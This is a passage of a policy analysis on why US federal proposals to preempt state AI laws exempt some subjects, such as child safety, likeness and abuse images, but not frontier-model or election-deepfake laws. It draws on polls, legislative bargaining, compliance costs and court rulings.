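The polls' questions differ too much for gaps of a few points between their results to be meaningful. Boston University asked respondents to rate a statement without showing them an argument against it, which tends to raise agreement. The Maryland researchers brief respondents on each proposal before asking their opinion. Demand Progress and Common Sense Media both campaigned against preemption, but the university figures are about as high as theirs.

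The AI Policy Institute's 78 percent figure should be read more cautiously, because the poll's "no regulation" option made users alone responsible for illegal activity, and few people would choose that. The lead was smaller when the alternative was milder, with 65 percent preferring required government review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferring voluntary review. Support for mandatory safety testing before release was 71 percent overall and 72 percent among Republicans. Both requirements still had large majorities in both parties.

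Voters might feel more strongly about some subjects than others, even if they support rules on all of them. The closest comparison is *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), a poll of the home districts of the Great American AI Act's two sponsors by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. In Obernolte's California district, 56 percent of 866 likely voters opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic risk, and 58 percent opposed weakening its chatbot laws. But 53 percent said they would be less likely to back a candidate who weakened the chatbot laws, compared with 43 percent for the catastrophic-risk laws.

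The Massachusetts results show a similar gap, 66 percent to 58, but they are weaker evidence because voters there were judging frontier-model and companion-chatbot laws that their state does not have. The California gap could make a member of Congress slightly more nervous about chatbots, but it is too small to explain why one subject appears on lists of exemptions and the other never does.

Preemption itself is unpopular. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports a November 2025 YouGov survey that asked about using the annual defense bill to stop states from regulating AI. Republican leaders pursued the idea even though voters opposed it by 57 percent to 19. Trump voters opposed it by 43 to 25, with 32 percent unsure, so the institute's statement that majorities across parties opposed it is too strong.

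In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50 percent would let them do so until Congress passes a federal law. The institute adds the last two groups and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But the 50 percent might accept preemption paired with a federal law, which is what the Great American AI Act offered.

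In a Demand Progress poll, voters preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed to a single national standard, by 53 percent to 34. Republicans preferred the single standard, 46 to 38. Public opinion therefore helps explain why preemption without federal rules is hard to pass and why its sponsors began offering such rules, but it does little to explain which state laws they spared.

### A constituency with a vote the sponsors need

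The treatment of likeness laws has closely tracked the need for Marsha Blackburn's support. The House passed its moratorium without naming likeness. In the Senate, Blackburn, who represents Tennessee's music industry, was one of the few Republicans who could sink the provision, and likeness was added to the list of exemptions. The December order, which needed no votes, left it out. By March 2026 the White House needed her support again, and its framework suggested a federal rule on digital replicas.

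Something similar happened with frontier models in the House, where Obernolte needed a Democrat and Lori Trahan had become alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Their draft was the first published text to pair preemption of state frontier-model laws with federal duties for the companies those laws cover. AI safety groups existed in 2025, but nobody whose vote Cruz needed had made their concerns a condition of support.

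California shows how much a state's exemptions depend on its members of Congress acting together. It won its waiver for car standards in 1967 because its delegation voted as a bloc across party lines. But in 2026, a California Republican co-wrote the draft that would have displaced SB 53. The state's Democrats could not have stopped the 2025 moratorium by themselves, since it was part of a budget bill that Republicans could pass alone.

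This explanation fails for child sexual abuse material. House Republicans added the exception for criminal penalties in May 2025, before Blackburn began bargaining, and later texts continued to protect state laws on the subject regardless of who was negotiating. Hardly anyone would defend such images, so the exemption didn't need a particular legislator to fight for it. The explanation fails in a different way for elections. Election deepfake laws protect members of Congress as candidates, and many of their votes were needed, yet nobody seems to have made an exemption for those laws a condition of support.

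### Which party runs the states

Many of the differences in the table line up with which party controls the state. California, New York and Illinois have the only frontier-model laws, and Democrats run all three. Democrats also run Colorado, whose law on algorithmic discrimination the White House singled out. Republican-led Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, and Republican-led Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have chatbot laws. A Republican senator can therefore vote to override SB 53, California's frontier-model law, without overriding a similar law in their own state.

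But preemption campaigns helped create that pattern. Republican legislators in Tennessee, Utah, Florida and Nebraska considered frontier-model rules in 2026, and the bills stalled or shrank after federal pressure, according to MultiState. Some might have failed anyway. If one had passed, preemption would have overridden a Republican state's law, and its senators might have asked for an exemption.

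Voters in Republican-governed states do not seem to have been the obstacle. In *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, Stanciuc (2026) reported strong support for safety rules in two such states.

Adoption by Republican states was not enough to get a type of law exempted. Texas and Montana, both Republican-run, have election deepfake laws, and Texas's is among the strictest in the country, yet the Blackburn–Cruz list left out elections.

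### Who pays for compliance

Laws on AI-made abuse images mostly punish the people who make or share them, so exempting those laws places almost no burden on AI companies. The ELVIS Act also covers toolmakers, but mainly those whose products exist to copy particular people without permission. Frontier-model laws impose duties only on AI developers, the companies that most want a single national rule. Colorado's discrimination law put duties on both developers and the businesses that use their systems. This explanation, that sponsors exempt the laws their industry supporters can most easily accept, roughly fits the top and bottom of the table.

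Chatbot laws are the main difficulty. They bind AI companies directly, and California's lets injured people sue. But section 8(b) exempted child safety without limiting the exemption to general laws, and the FRONTIER Act protects state rules for minors. After the suicides of several teenage chatbot users, sponsors apparently judged that preempting child-safety rules would hurt them more than it would help the companies.

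Frontier-model laws also seem to cost companies too little to explain the effort to remove them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and a thin safety framework is enough to comply. The companies probably worry more about later laws. Illinois added an annual audit within a year of California's statute, and other states could add stricter duties. That would explain why the Great American AI Act bars states from passing new laws on development as well as from enforcing old ones, even though it would subject developers to stricter federal audits than any state requires.

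The burdens can also fall on different technology companies. Meta had more to gain from the June 2026 package than frontier-model developers did, so the exemptions that "industry" supports in a preemption deal can be quite different depending on which companies are pushing for it.

Election deepfake laws mainly burden campaigns and advertisers, so AI companies could agree to exempt those laws from preemption and lose little. But a bill will include such an exemption only if somebody asks for it.

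### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, three days before the House passed its moratorium. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Cruz sponsored the act in the Senate.

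Existing federal regulation only partly explains how state laws on sexual images fared. Congress may be more likely to spare state laws on a subject it has already regulated, since companies must comply with a federal rule in any case. But the House moratorium would have suspended many state civil laws against sexual deepfakes, despite the federal law on the subject.

The explanation fits other subjects less well. No federal law covered digital replicas when likeness appeared on the Blackburn–Cruz list. Federal law had long banned racial discrimination in hiring and lending, but that did not protect Colorado's AI law from the White House.

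A federal law can also make preemption easier to justify, because overriding state laws then does not leave a gap in protection. The NO FAKES Act and the June package both use federal rules this way. But the Senate has acted on sexual deepfakes without exchanging federal rules for preemption. In January 2026 it passed the DEFIANCE Act, which lets victims sue the people who make and share the images.

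### Election deepfakes and the First Amendment

Thirty-one states have passed laws on election deepfakes, compared with three that have frontier-model laws. Yet only Blackburn's March 2026 draft names election-deepfake laws as exempt, in the NO FAKES Act's preemption clause. A lack of voter support does not explain why other proposals leave them out. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the later survey report found 84 percent support for a ban on campaign deepfakes in 2024, 80 percent in 2025 and 82 percent in 2026, using similar questions.

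However, these laws are unusually open to constitutional challenge because they restrict speech about candidates. California passed two in September 2024. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of deceptive election material, including AI-made images of candidates, and AB 2655 required large online platforms to block such material. The challengers included Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", the satirical site the Babylon Bee, and Musk's X Corp.

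In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled against both AB 2839 and AB 2655. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) granted the challengers summary judgment on AB 2839 and found the entire law unconstitutional, according to the case page *Kohls v. Bonta* by HLLI, which represents Kohls. He ruled against AB 2655 because Section 230, the federal immunity for websites, overrode it, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

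California appealed the AB 2655 ruling to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The challengers answered on 11 March, according to HLLI. They argue that Section 230 preempts the law and that the law also violates the First Amendment.

Congress wrote Section 230 and could amend it to let a law like AB 2655 stand, at least until a court reached the free-speech claim. It cannot do the same for AB 2839, which was struck down on free-speech grounds. Even if Congress exempted state election-deepfake laws from preemption, a court could still strike them down.

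Minnesota's law is in a stronger position for now. It criminalizes sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election, knowing it is fake and intending to hurt a candidate's reputation or influence the result. X Corp. sued in 2025, claiming that the law violates the First Amendment and that Section 230 preempts it. The court put the constitutional claims on hold while a related case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, was on appeal, but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

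In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino rejected X's Section 230 challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law because X had not shown the harm needed for standing to sue, as Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports. The ruling did not address X's free-speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Because Minnesota kept its law on standing grounds, other states can learn little from the ruling about whether their own laws would survive.

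Laws on sexual deepfakes probably have a better chance in court than election laws. A guest on MPR News (2026) argued that Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools would be easier to defend than California's election law, because California was restricting political speech. A judge refused to block the nudification ban, but this is weak evidence for that argument because, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the decision rested partly on xAI's delay in suing.

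Legal weakness can't fully explain why these laws fared differently. Age checks for minors also face serious free-speech objections, yet the drafters protected state child-safety laws. Colorado's discrimination law was legally vulnerable too, and the White House responded by attacking it, while the federal texts mostly ignored election laws.

Part of the reason may be that many voters share free-speech concerns about election rules. *Americans worry about AI in politics*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, reports a Morning Consult survey in which 45 percent of registered voters were very or extremely concerned that rules on election-related AI content could be abused to suppress criticism of politicians. It also reports that 60 percent thought AI-generated content a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it. Election rules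 are therefore a popular cause, but politicians who back them can be accused of suppressing criticism, a risk that laws on child abuse images do not carry.

Politicians also have personal interests on both sides. Candidates can be victims of deepfakes, and the Washington State law gives them the right to sue, but some campaigns also make deepfakes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026) describes campaigns in Georgia using AI to fabricate statements by opponents, and political strategists told The Express Tribune (2026) that AI videos can be persuasive. It is hard to tell whether these interests explain how Congress has acted. If members mainly feared becoming victims, a federal ban should have moved quickly, and it has not.

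That ban is the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, sponsored in the Senate by Amy Klobuchar. It would prohibit distributing deceptive AI-made audio or video of candidates for federal office to influence an election or raise money. As of June 2026, neither chamber had moved it past introduction, according to Steptoe. Sponsors of preemption therefore have no ready-made federal rule to offer in exchange for the state election deepfake laws, whereas for likeness laws they had the NO FAKES Act.

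Klobuchar also sponsors the NO FAKES Act, which may be why its preemption clause spares election laws. Otherwise, whether election laws survive has mostly depended on how broadly each proposal preempts state law. The 2025 proposals covered AI in general, so leaving elections off the list of exemptions put civil election laws at risk. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act cover a narrower field, so election laws survive without anyone having asked for an exemption.

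### Whether exemptions split the opposition

Sponsors could use exemptions to divide their opponents. Musicians and parents would get what they wanted and stop opposing preemption, leaving the groups worried about catastrophic risk to fight it alone.

The Blackburn–Cruz deal was the clearest test, and it failed within a day. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects reactions from children's groups, unions, consumer advocates and others. The deal's list of exemptions omitted frontier models, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI safety, objected instead that the burden test would catch laws protecting children and "even the ELVIS Act". The exemptions for those laws were meant to win other groups' support.

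The evidence on musicians is thinner. Songwriters of North America rejected the deal, and the committee's collection includes a statement from the Writers Guild of America East but none from a record-label or performers' group. Some of these groups may have been satisfied with the exemption, or Cantwell's staff, who were gathering opposition, may not have had statements from them.

An exemption offers little to a group that state law already protects, because if the bill fails, the group keeps the same protection without having to rely on the exemption's wording. A federal substitute for the state law offers the group something new. Child-safety advocates lobbied to add the GUARD Act to the June 2026 package, though many remained uneasy about preemption. They would have had no reason to do so if they only wanted to defeat the package.

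Parents' groups also rejected a substitute they thought weaker than state law. In March 2026, the National Parents Union denounced the House's KIDS Act in *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026), saying it "guts stronger state protections" and gives technology companies a legal shield.

The Great American AI Act reversed the offer by including federal duties to satisfy people worried about frontier models, but this time the other groups did not accept it. Before the draft's release, the Tech Oversight Project and more than 40 child-safety, labor, environmental and watchdog groups urged Trahan to reject any deal involving state AI laws. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected soon after, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

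People focused on catastrophic risk were less united. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock praised the draft's federal rules but opposed how broadly it would preempt state law. If he is right that a narrower clause would satisfy most AI safety groups and many child-safety advocates, narrowing the preemption would divide the coalition more than any list of exemptions would.

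Exemptions have worked better on individual legislators than on organized groups. The Blackburn–Cruz list of exemptions won Blackburn's support for about a day. In Tennessee, the White House's exemption for child safety let state senator Ken Yager drop the frontier-model half of his bill and keep the chatbot half.
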